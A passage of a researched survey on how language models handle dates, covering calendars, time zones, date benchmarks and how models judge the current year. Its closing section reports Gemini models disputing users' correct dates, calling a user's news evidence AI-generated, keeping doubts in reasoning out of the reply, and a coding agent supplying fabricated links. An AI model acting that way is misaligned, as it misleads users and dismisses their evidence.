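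### Fragmented or just rare?

A tokenizer is more likely to split a year that rarely appears in text, and the model also has fewer examples of it to learn from. Either could produce the correlation in *Date Fragments*.

OLMo best fits the explanation that fragmentation lowers accuracy, because its fragmentation ratio rises most after 2025 and its accuracy falls most. Qwen is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Its tokeniser separates every digit, so it splits 2015 and 2035 in the same places, yet the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 11.5 points on future dates. Qwen's fragmentation ratio still rises from 0.49 to 0.58, so the ratio must also depend on something besides where the tokeniser splits the date.

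A larger study by the same three researchers and a fourth, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result for English. The researchers tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages. The correlation between fragmentation and accuracy in date arithmetic was only −0.17 in English, but −0.89 in Arabic and −0.97 in Hausa, a West African language. They also fitted a statistical model to 285,000 answers, allowing for each question's difficulty and each model's general ability, and found that fragmentation had almost no effect in English, German and Chinese. A better predictor was how accurately a linear formula could recover dates from a model's internal vectors.

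In Arabic and Hausa, fragmentation was the stronger predictor. Gemma 3's tokeniser breaks even the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. But the web collection the authors used to compare languages has 300 gigabytes of English and only 0.3 of Hausa, so fragmentation and rarity are just as hard to separate there. The authors describe their evidence as correlational.

To test the effect of the cuts directly, Zheng and colleagues kept the text of 20 general benchmarks the same and changed only how it was cut into tokens. With random cuts that did not appear in training, Qwen2.5 7B kept 93% of its performance, Llama 3.1 8B 88% and OLMo-2-7B 73%. Cutting the text into single characters reduced performance further, to 62% for OLMo. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) applies the same method to several languages and finds that robustness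 differs between them.

How a number is split into tokens can greatly affect a model's arithmetic. When Zheng and colleagues grouped digits in threes from the right, as people do with commas, Llama's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Singh and Strouse (*Tokenization counts*, 2024) had found a similar benefit for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither experiment involved dates, whose parts are much shorter than the numbers tested.

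Training can also overcome a poor split. In *PRIMETIME*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025) asked models to convert untidy dates such as `Feb/Sun 26th,7111 ,1 AM 45` into the standard format. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got none right. After further training on 5,000 examples it got 99% right, and after 50,000 it got all of them right. The tokeniser stayed the same throughout, so it was not what had stopped the model. The test dates came from the same generator as the training dates, so the model may do worse on other kinds of untidy date.

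On this evidence, language models probably do worse on unusual dates in English mostly because they saw few of them in training. Splitting dates into smaller tokens may also contribute, particularly in languages with little training text.

### Ambiguous dates

A date like 03/04/05 is ambiguous even when it is tokenised well. It could mean 3 April 2005, 4 March 2005 or 5 April 2003, and all three readings assume the 21st century.

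The main benchmarks don't test whether a model chooses the reading its user meant when a date is ambiguous. *Date Fragments* accepts any valid reading. For the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, it accepts both 18 November 1997 (counting from 5 April) and 17 December 1997 (counting from 4 May). *PRIMETIME* leaves out two-digit years and months written as numbers.

*Kanana* (2025), a report on a family of Korean and English models, includes a sample answer that shows how context can help. In converting a list of four dates, the model read `01/02/2022` with the month first and `02-01-22` with the day first, making both 2 January 2022. This is reasonable, because the list also contained `12/31/2021` and `31-12-21`, which each allow only one order of day and month. The answer included a warning that the years in the hyphenated dates were uncertain, but not that `01/02/2022` might be 1 February.

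Models may also accept dates that stricter software would reject. One question in *Date Fragments* asks whether `20251403` is the same date as 14 March 2025, and the expected answer is yes. A program that reads the digits as year, month and day would reject the date because 14 is not a valid month.

### Other calendars

In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) tested six models on converting dates from 1960 to 2060 between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (Indian) calendars. The models averaged 34.5% accuracy, which may overstate their ability because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was yes.

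Accuracy dropped sharply for future dates. All six models were also worse at converting dates to the Gregorian calendar than from it, by 4 to 17 points. The authors suspect that training text more often starts from a Gregorian date. When they let GPT-4o write code that called a calendar converter, its accuracy reached 95%.

Japan's traditional calendar restarts its year count with each new era. The Heisei era ended in its 31st year, on 30 April 2019, and Reiwa began the next day. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 converted years almost perfectly but had trouble with periods that crossed from one era into another. Ten years after Heisei 27 is Reiwa 7, but several models gave answers like "Heisei 37", which adds the ten years correctly but ignores the end of the era.

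Sasaki and colleagues could search the training text of one Japanese model. The model's accuracy across an era change had a correlation of 0.996 with how often years from the later era appeared in that text. This is more direct evidence that rarity affects accuracy than the English studies offer, although it rests on only four era changes.

### Results for newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025. The probe results cover only Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the newest model in *SPAN* was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 study by Bhatia, Isa and colleagues measured how GPT-5's tokeniser splits dates, but the strongest commercial model it questioned was GPT-4o.

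*PRIMETIME* has the most recent results. Depending on the wording of the prompt, GPT-5 scored between 89% and 98% on the paper's untidy dates, Gemini 2.5 Pro between 82% and 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 between 70% and 92%. The best of six conventional date-reading programs scored 36%. Each model score comes from a single run of 100 dates, and all three models were out of date by the end of 2026.

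## Calendar calculations at leap days, clock changes and impossible dates

A model that has read a date correctly may still have to calculate with it, for example to find a deadline 90 days away or the time of a call in another city. Without other software, a language model must do these calculations itself, either in text it writes before the answer or internally, without writing out the steps.

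### Three calculations, step by step

*DateSAT* (2026), which presents a program for solving problems about dates, defines a date as three whole numbers for the year, month and day. The date is valid if the month is between 1 and 12 and the day is between 1 and the number of days in that month of that year. A period also consists of three numbers, and adding it to a date one number at a time can produce an invalid date. For example, adding one month to 31 January 2027 gives (2027, 2, 31), but February 2027 has only 28 days. Adding days avoids this problem because a given number of days has a fixed length, whereas the length of a month varies from 28 to 31 days.

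Even a plain count of days requires the leap-year rule if the period includes the end of February. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives the example of 25 February to 10 March 2024:

1. 2024 is divisible by 4 and does not end in 00, so February has 29 days.
2. From 25 February to 29 February is 4 days.
3. From 29 February to 10 March is 10 days, which makes 14.

In 2023 the answer would be 13. Counting both the first and the last day gives 15 for 2024. An answer that is off by one day can therefore come from either the leap-year rule or the counting method.

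The ISO week of 1 January 2021 takes longer, because it depends on the weekday. *Using Simple Linear Models with Truncation to Determine the Gregorian Day of the Week* (2025) notes that a weekday calculation has to keep track of centuries, years, months, weeks and days. One way to do it is to start from a known weekday:

1. 1 January 2000 was a Saturday. The next 21 years moved the weekday forward by 21 days, plus one for each of the six leap years from 2000 to 2020. That makes 27 days, or three weeks and six days, so 1 January 2021 was a Friday.
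2. The week's Thursday, which decides its ISO year, was 31 December 2020, so the ISO year is 2020.
3. The first Thursday of 2020 was 2 January, the 2nd day of the year, and 31 December was the 366th. They are 364 days apart, or exactly 52 weeks, so this is week 53.

The answer is 2020-W53. Missing one leap day in the first step would make 1 January a Thursday and change the answer to week 1 of 2021.

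Finding the time one minute after 1:59 a.m. on 8 March 2026 in New York takes very little arithmetic but requires knowledge of the local rules:

1. 8 March is the second Sunday of the month, so the clocks skip from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m.
2. Before the change, New York is 5 hours behind UTC, so 1:59 a.m. is 06:59 UTC.
3. One minute later it is 07:00 UTC.
4. From that moment New York is only 4 hours behind, so the local time is 3:00 a.m.

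The full answer is `2026-03-08T03:00:00-04:00`. In Phoenix, which does not change its clocks, the answer to the same question is 2:00 a.m.

### Leap years and counting errors

In 2024 the leading models were poor at counting days. In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet 1,850 questions about date and time arithmetic. The models got 59–76% right when adding or subtracting a length of time, but only 13.5–16% when finding the difference between two dates or times. The most common error on the difference questions was being off by exactly one day, which accounted for about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini's.

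Miscounting leap years was another frequent cause of error. In one question, Stella was born on 16 December 1999 and William on 3 October 2000, and the model has to give Stella's age in days when William was 400 days old. Stella is 292 days older, so the answer is 692. A model that leaves out 29 February 2000 gets 691. Models also sometimes counted in the wrong direction. For the time from 11 February to 11 October 2002, they gave four months, which is the time from October to the following February, instead of eight.

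The researchers had removed questions that focused on corner cases or needed a memorised calendar, so these failures happened on fairly ordinary dates. The models are now old, but small models released later still make similar mistakes. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) reports that three of them made 31 January a Tuesday in a year when 1 January is a Monday. The correct day is Wednesday, because 31 January is 30 days later, which is four weeks and two days.

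Models can get weekdays wrong even when they are shown the whole calendar. Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025), in *Lost in Time*, showed seven models pictures of full-year calendars and asked for the weekdays of particular dates. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering, got 80% right. The others scored between 12% and 47%, and guessing would give about 14%. The better commercial models did well on holidays such as Christmas, perhaps because their training data often mention the weekdays of those dates. Accuracy fell on questions such as the weekday of the 153rd day of the year, which is 2 June in a common year and 1 June in a leap year. The test had only 60 questions, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

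### Time zones

The models in *Test of Time* scored 74–90% on time zone questions, their best category. Fatemi and colleagues suggest this is because the internet has so much information about time zones. A simpler explanation is that the questions supply the offsets. In the published example, a flight leaves at 11:08 UTC and lands at 7:23:20 p.m. Indian time, with the offset +0530 written beside the landing time.

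In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) tested eight open models on 332,928 questions that covered 289 places and named only the cities. The best model, Llama 3 70B, was almost perfect at adding hours to a time in one place. It got 56.1% right when it had to give the current time in another city, and 33.4% when it had to do both, although the paper's introduction gives 25.4% for the best model.

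One of the researchers sorted a sample of 200 wrong answers to the hardest questions by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong UTC offset for at least one place | 48.2% |
| Mistake in handling daylight saving time | 25.3% |
| Both offsets right, but the wrong difference between them | 22.3% |

These percentages do not give whole numbers of answers out of 200, so the researcher probably left out some answers. Even so, most of the errors involved an offset or a daylight saving rule, and fewer than a quarter were subtraction mistakes.

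When asked directly, the model gave the correct time zone offset for 90% of the places. Adding the time zones to the hardest questions raised its accuracy to 76.3%, and most of the improvement was for places whose offset it had already given correctly. The model seems to have often failed to use a fact in a longer calculation even when it could state that fact on its own. Where the clocks change, one offset per city is also not enough, because the correct offset depends on the date.

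Accuracy also depended on how familiar the place names were. The researchers estimated familiarity from how predictable each name was to the model in a simple sentence. Llama 3 70B's accuracy was 53.9% for pairs of fairly predictable names and 29.9% for pairs of the least predictable ones. The researchers found no clear advantage for Western or richer countries.

### CivilTime-Bench

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduced CivilTime-Bench, which tests a wider range of problems, including clock changes, time zones, the international date line, ISO weeks and business days. The researchers generated 60,011 training questions and 10,000 test questions from templates, mostly using time zone rules for 2024 to 2026. They also had GPT-5 Pro write 500 more realistic questions about topics such as meetings, billing deadlines and computer logs, and three people checked these questions.

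Each answer must take one of five forms:

- `ABSTAIN`, if no valid answer exists
- a date or an ISO week, such as `2020-W53`
- a time with its UTC offset
- two times joined by `||`, for a clock time that occurs twice
- two times joined by `..`, for an interval

The scoring program removes the text around an answer and standardises small differences in format, such as missing seconds. It then requires an exact match, so an answer one minute out scores nothing.

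The table shows accuracy on the 500 realistic questions. "Format explained" means the prompt described the answer forms and time conventions. The examples were solved questions of the same type, and the fine-tuned models were trained further on the 60,011 questions.

| Model | No help | Format explained | 2 examples | 8 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% | 76.6% | 67.8% | Not tried |
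| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% | 71.2% | 63.6% | Not tried |
| Phi-4 14B | 28.0% | 45.0% | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 20.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 30.2% | 36.8% | 41.4% | Unusable |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 13.2% | 41.0% | 51.8% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unusable | 28.8% | 36.8% | 42.2% | 39.6% |

The lowest scores are partly due to answers in the wrong format. Without help, only 29.4% of Qwen's answers were in a valid format, and Llama mostly repeated the prompt because it was a base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions. Once the prompt explained the format, all of Phi-4's answers to the realistic questions followed it, but more than half were still wrong.

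Gemma got 55% of the template questions about skipped hours right when the format was explained, but Gemma, Mistral and Qwen all scored below 2% on questions that crossed the date line and no more than 3% on those about business days. The date-line questions include conversions from Honolulu to Kiritimati, in the central Pacific, where clocks show the same time as in Honolulu but the date is one day later.

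In the paper's table and description, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite appear to get worse with more examples, but the researchers counted every missing answer as wrong. They had answers to 478 questions with two examples and only 412 with eight. Among the answers they had, GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose from 80% (383 of 478) to 82% (339 of 412), and Gemini's rose from 74% to 77%. Unless the missing questions were unusually easy, the extra examples did not harm either model.

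### What fine-tuning taught the models

Fine-tuning on the 60,011 training questions produced high scores on new questions from the same templates but much lower scores on the realistic ones:

| Fine-tuned model | Template questions | Realistic questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 39.6% | 47.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | 81.4% | 45.2% | 36.2 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 74.6% | 36.6% | 38.0 points |

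Gemma also reached 74.6% on the template questions, but its answers to the realistic ones were unusable. Qwen's answers were unusable only on the template questions, where they did not match the question numbers.

A model that has learned how clock changes work should apply the rule however the question is worded. The realistic questions were also not much harder than the template ones. GPT-5-nano, with no fine-tuning, scored 76.9% on a sample of the template questions and 73.2% on the realistic ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored about 57% and 58%. The large drop after fine-tuning therefore suggests that the models learned many patterns that worked only for the templates.

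The templates made it easy for a model to learn many of the answers without learning the rules behind them. The date-line questions used three starting zones, three destinations and five durations, all in late December 2025. The ISO week questions used selected dates near New Year, such as 31 December 2020. Similarly, a model trained on daily sales from 1990 to 2026 could fit every leap day in its data without learning that 2100 is not a leap year.

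Mistral scored 45.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 20.8% when the prompt only explained the format. On the same comparison, Phi-4 fell from 45.0% to 36.6%. For Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen, eight examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on 60,011 questions.

Part of the gap comes from differences between the two sets of questions. The template questions about ISO weeks require an answer like `2020-W53`, but the 25 realistic ones require a date, so a fine-tuned model could lose marks for answering in the form it had learned. Another 25 realistic questions ask for the first day of a week, a type missing from the 10,000 template questions. These 50 questions can explain at most 10 points of the 36- to 47-point gap.

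Missing answers also affect these scores. Mistral's results cover only 8,532 of the 10,000 template questions and 432 of the 500 realistic ones. On the questions with answers, it was right about 95% of the time for template questions and 52% for realistic ones, so correcting for the missing answers widens the gap between the two sets.

### Errors in the answer key

The CivilTime-Bench appendix reports a serious flaw in the questions about clock times that occur twice. The answer should normally be two different moments, such as 1:30 a.m. before and after the clocks go back. The 10,000-question set has 1,134 of these questions, and in 964 of them the stored answer lists the same moment twice.

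The scoring program reduces such a pair to a single time. If the clock time did occur twice, the program accepts an answer that misses the repetition and rejects one that gives both moments. With the format explained, Mistral scored 69% on this type of question but 16.2% on the template questions overall, so nearly half of its correct answers came from this type. The same program generated the training questions, so fine-tuning may have taught the models to repeat the error.

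The realistic questions are probably more reliable because people checked them, but there are only 500. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. For question types with only 25 examples, the margin is nearly 20 points, which is too wide to rank the models.

### Impossible dates

A model that receives an impossible date can reject it, silently change it to a valid date or treat it as real. If someone asks for the weekday of 29 February 2027, a model that moves the date back to 28 February should answer Sunday, and one that moves it forward to 1 March should answer Monday. If the model answers only "Monday", the user cannot tell whether it changed the date or treated 29 February as real.

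Das (2026), in *TIME*, tested whether models notice impossible dates without being told to look for them. Each user message had a timestamp, and in 11 of the 77 scenarios the timestamp was impossible, such as 30 February 2028. The model passed if its reply pointed out the problem. Qwen3 32B missed most of the invalid timestamps when it answered directly. It did better when it wrote out its reasoning first, although reasoning helped much less with other anomalies, such as time running backwards between messages.

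Das ran each scenario ten times, but 11 scenarios are too few for a precise error rate. GPT-5.2 judged each reply using only its text and the pass condition, and occasionally passed a bad reply or failed a good one. The test also measures attention as much as knowledge of the calendar, because a model might ignore a bad timestamp in the background but reject the same date in a direct question.

Models can also reject real dates. In an example from *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B called 1 July 1963 "not a valid date", saying it came before the birth of the computer. It then answered the user's unrelated question. Dates before computers are still valid, so the model seems to have confused a date when the conversation was unlikely to happen with one that doesn't exist.

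Language models sometimes produce impossible dates, such as Command R+'s "July 273, 2039" and the "Heisei 37" that several models gave instead of Reiwa 7. Date libraries often catch impossible results, but nothing checks a language model's answer unless someone adds a separate test.

None of these studies measures how often models reject an impossible date or time, repair it or invent an answer. CivilTime-Bench comes closest, since its `ABSTAIN` answer is meant partly for times that do not exist. But its template questions about skipped hours include instructions for handling the missing time and have an ordinary time as the correct answer, so they test whether a model can repair a time when asked. The benchmark's main results tables also do not show how often models abstained correctly.

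### Reasoning models and calendar libraries

A model that writes out its working can follow the steps of a date calculation one at a time, which probably helps to explain o1's lead on the calendar pictures. The open models in CivilTime-Bench had little room to do this, because the researchers limited their responses to 128 tokens, and to 50 in most of the fine-tuned runs. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do with a higher limit. But step-by-step answers are not always better. Holtermann and colleagues found that asking for them made Llama 2 and Llama 3 worse at simple tasks, and that some answers solved a harder problem than the one in the question.

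None of these studies tested the strongest reasoning models of late 2026. GPT-5-nano, the best model in CivilTime-Bench, was the smallest of its family. The results therefore show which calculations cause errors, but not how often the best current models fail.

A model can also leave the calculation to other software. An early system, *Toolformer* (2023), could call a calendar that returned the current date. On one set of date questions, it used the calendar for 54.8% of the examples, and the paper attributes all of the improvement over other models to the calendar. On questions about facts that change over time, it used the calendar for only 0.2%. Answering those would ideally have taken a calendar call and then a search, but the system could make only one call per question.

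Later tools do the arithmetic as well. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes three: one adds days to a date, one counts the days between two dates, and one finds the weekday for a date. They leave the model little to work out in the 14-day example above. They can't find the time one minute after 1:59 a.m. in New York, because they don't handle clock times or time zones. The tool that adds days also accepts no other unit, so a model that needs the date one month after 31 January must supply the number of days itself.

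The clearest measured benefit comes from Miao and colleagues' test of six calendars, where access to a calendar converter raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 95%. They used the same converter to produce the reference answers, so the 95% measures agreement with the converter, and any mistake in its calendar tables would have counted as correct. Since the converter did the difficult calculations, the remaining errors probably came mainly from misreading the question or writing the wrong code.

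Code can also give the wrong answer when the library has no bug. In Python, the obvious way to add one minute to 1:59 a.m. on 8 March 2026 in New York gives 2:00 a.m., which does not exist. Python's standard `datetime` type changes the clock reading without checking whether the result falls in a gap. To get 3:00 a.m., the program has to convert the time to UTC, add the minute and convert it back. A model that writes the shorter version will return a wrong time that appears to come from reliable software.

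The faulty answer key in CivilTime-Bench is another example. The benchmark used a standard time zone library, but its program still stored the same moment twice in hundreds of answers.

A library also cannot determine what the user meant, such as which reading of an ambiguous date is right or whether a contract counts both the first and last day. For future times, it needs an up-to-date time zone database.

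The outcome for an impossible date depends on both the library and the model. Python's library returns an error, which the model can pass on to the user. JavaScript's changes the date without returning an error, so the model may not detect the problem.

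## How a language model judges what year it is

Many date calculations start from today's date, which a conventional program reads from the computer's clock. A language model has no clock, so unless its input includes the date or it has a tool that returns one, its only evidence is training text that ended months or years earlier. Much of its output still depends on which year it treats as the present. For example, it has to place the 2026 Winter Olympics in the past or the future, and it may have to choose a year to search for when someone asks for the best current phones.

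*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. One infers the year from the verb tenses the model uses, and the other asks the model directly. The results usually agree in models that have finished training, but attempts to change that year affect them very differently.

### The year implied by verb tense

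The tense test gives a model an unfinished sentence such as "In 2019 there" and records how probable the model makes each possible next word. *Was* and *were* count as past, while *is*, *are* and *will* count as present or future. The researchers grouped the last three because English often uses the present for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The implied year is the first year y for which, after the words "In y there",

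P(was or were) < P(is, are or will)

A model can learn this pattern without reading any document that states today's date. People wrote about 2015 in the future tense before it began, in the present tense during the year, and in the past tense afterward. In text that ends in December 2023, people have had eight years to write about 2015 in the past tense but have barely begun to do so for 2023. Past-tense sentences therefore make up a smaller share of the text about years near the end of the training data.

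The researchers tried the test on 13 base models with known training cutoffs between 2020 and 2023. The implied year matched the cutoff year for four models, was off by one year for seven, and was off by two years for the other two. The average error was 0.85 years. Eight of the nine wrong years were too early, probably because people had not had long to write in the past tense about the last year or two before the cutoff.

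Adding a month to the sentence reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months. More than half of that error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose switch came in January 2029, five years late. The other twelve were off by less than five months on average. An older method, which picks the month whose version of Wikipedia text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on the same 13 models.

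OLMo2's maker, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data, so the researchers could compare the model with the text it learned from. They sampled both stages of the training, a large general web collection and then a smaller, more selective one, and counted how often each year appeared with each tense. Applying the same definition to the counts gave similar years:

| Source of the implied year | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
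|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of year and tense in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

In the second stage, the years implied by the models and the counts all moved later, which supports the explanation that the tenses in the training text determine the implied year.

Other sentences with a written year produced a similar switch, but the names of events did not. OLMo2 still favoured the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", although those Games took place more than two years after its training data ended. Answers to questions about the latest winner or office-holder did not point to a consistent year. The base models named the person or place that was current in 2023 only 4% of the time and an older one 81%. The models may have favoured earlier winners because those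 had more time to appear in the training text.

### A direction that separates past years from future ones

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the part of OLMo2-7B that links a year to a tense. Each token's vector marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers searched for a single direction in that space along which past and future years lie apart. They tested each candidate by swapping information between two sentences:

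1. The model reads "In 1960, there" and, separately, "In 2050, there".
2. The researchers take the position along the chosen direction from the second sentence and put it into the first, leaving the rest of the vector alone.
3. If the direction carries the information that determines tense, the model should now continue the sentence about 1960 with a present or future verb.

The researchers found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. When they changed the information, the model's output changed with it. This is stronger evidence than a probe, which shows only that information is present in a model.

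Several checks make it unlikely that the direction is an artifact of the method. Swapping along a random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, the share of pairs where both years called for the same tense anyway. The search found no such direction in a copy of the model with random weights. Swapping in information from phrases such as "In Amsterdam, there" mostly failed too. But swapping in information from numbers in sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", worked more than 90% of the time in some early layers and not at all in the last ones. The early layers therefore seem to treat any four-digit number like a year, and only later ones use the context.

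The direction marks the year in the sentence as past or future, and the present is only the point where one changes to the other. It does not store the current year the way a Unix count stores the current time, and there may be no single stored value of "now" that someone could update. The researchers searched for the direction in only one model, so other models may work differently.

### The year a model states

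Base models do badly when asked directly for the year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is", and averaged the answers. OLMo2-1B, whose verb tenses implied 2023, gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. OLMo2-7B gave an average of 2016. On average, the models assigned only about 6% probability to their answers.

The next stage of training, fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, made 2023 the most likely answer for both models on every prompt, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%. The comparison is not exact because the fine-tuned models received instructions while the base models received unfinished sentences, but the wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

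To find out which part of fine-tuning mattered, the researchers repeated it on OLMo2-1B with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021, with 19% probability. When they instead added 200 to every four-digit number, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions made the answers consistent, and the years in the examples determined which year the model gave.

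The researchers also switched off small parts of OLMo2-7B to see which ones affected the stated year. They found no location that mattered across different wordings of the question. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time. When they used the same method on the tense test, they found that the tokens of the year itself mattered.

### Attempts to change the year

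The simplest way to update a model's year is to state it in the system prompt, the text that a provider places before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is" and a target year there, testing each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that had seen such a line during fine-tuning gave the target year when asked in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in 1.7% of cases and was never outside 2019 to 2030. A version that had not seen such a line during fine-tuning stated the target year in 50.7% of cases and implied it in 1.4%.

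These percentages describe one small model. Others responded differently to the same kind of system prompt:

| Model | Stated year matched the target | Tense-implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models were not consistently better, and Gemma 3 4B's tenses matched the system prompt more often than its direct answers did. The general finding is therefore weaker than one would conclude from the 1.7% alone. Stating the year can change a model's tenses, but it did not do so reliably in any of the models tested.

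The test is also stricter than ordinary use. An implied year of 2028 counts as a failure when the target is 2029, and most of the targets are decades away from any date when someone would use these models. A provider usually needs to move a model forward by a year or two. The paper gives no separate success rate for such short moves, but its closest published example, a move from 2023 to 2029, worked for both measures.

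The other two methods change the model itself. One is the fine-tuning on shifted years that produced the answer 2223. The other is weight editing, which calculates a direct change to a few layers. The researchers made one set of edits for the stated year and another for the link between year and tense. The table shows results for versions of OLMo2-1B, and each cell gives the stated year, then the year implied by tense.

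| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit of the stated year | Edit of the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

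Fine-tuning moved the implied year much further forward than back. The implied year reached 2050 when the target was 2058, but stayed at 2020 when the target was 1988. The paper says the implied year falls back to about 2020 for all but the nearest targets. This is true of the past targets and of 2223, but not of 2058.

Editing the tenses moved the year implied by the model's verbs to within six years of all eight targets, and to the exact year for five. The edit was calculated from examples that gave the correct tense for 80% of the years between the old year and the target, which makes this accuracy less impressive. The edit also left the stated year at 2022 or 2023, so a model edited to use its verbs as if it were 2223 would still answer 2022 when asked the year. No experiment in the paper combined the two edits.

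### Models that dispute the date

When a date after the cutoff appears in a model's training text, it nearly always belongs to a forecast, a plan, a work of fiction or a typing error. Once the model is in use, the same date may be the current one. Several users have seen Google's Gemini models treat the current date as one of these other cases.

The best-known case comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who tried Gemini 3 shortly before its release in November 2025. In his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model rejected his statements that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images to prove the date, it replied that they were AI-generated and pointed out supposed signs of this in the thumbnails. Karpathy then realised he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and corrected its answer.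 Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* says the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024.

Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, in which case the model could have been following the wrong date in that prompt. That cannot explain a second case in the same article, where the system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, had asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. The model's reasoning, which Google shows to users in summarised form, treated the date as part of a fictional scenario and expressed doubt that GPT-5 existed. Its reply gave ordinary editing suggestions without mentioning these doubts.

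The problem continued into 2026. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, jefftk (2026) describes asking Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. Search had settled the matter for Karpathy, but here the model's reasoning treated the 2026 news reports in its search results as satire or an alternate reality, though its answer was correct. On another question, the model took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. jefftk found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of time and text on the supposed hypothetical.

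Users had reported similar behaviour before. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum post from April 2025, the model attributed the 2025 dates in a user's files to a faulty computer clock. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, Google's coding agent offered reference links to a user who was moving a website to a new format. The links it supplied led nowhere because the model had made them up, and it then explained why it treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini chat service gave the same user several current, working links.

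These are individual reports, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. The best evidence that it went beyond a few conversations is Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for developers. It recommends adding a line to the system prompt of Gemini 3 Flash that tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries and ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." A separate recommended line gives the training cutoff as January 2025. The reminder about the year suggests that supplying the date is not always enough.

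### Which year comes next

In January 2026, several systems gave wrong answers to the question "is 2027 next year". Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, quotes an answer from AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The answer gave 2028 as next year and described 2027 as "two years away from the current year (2026)". Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* reports a different answer, which gave the current year as 2025.

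Giving the current year as 2025 is a mistake about the date. The first answer gives the correct year but miscalculates how far away 2027 is. It may have combined the correct year with a sentence written in 2025, when 2027 was two years away. AI Overviews draw on web pages, and many are not updated at New Year.

OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began with "No", then corrected themselves. In its next sentence, Claude gave the date as Thursday 15 January 2026 and said that next year would be 2027. A model produces its answer from left to right, so "No" came before it had written out the date. "No" was the right answer until the end of 2025, and would have been right throughout the model's training text. It may therefore have been more probable than "Yes" until the model had written out its reasoning. Gemini 3 answered correctly, although it had disputed the date in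 November. Mint also found no such error in Google's AI Mode, which used Gemini 3.

AI Overviews had already given the wrong year in May 2025. According to Android Authority (2025), Google corrected that answer and said it was working on an update for this type of issue. The mistake in January suggests that the update either did not cover questions about next year or stopped working when the year changed.

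### What a stated date changes in a deployed model

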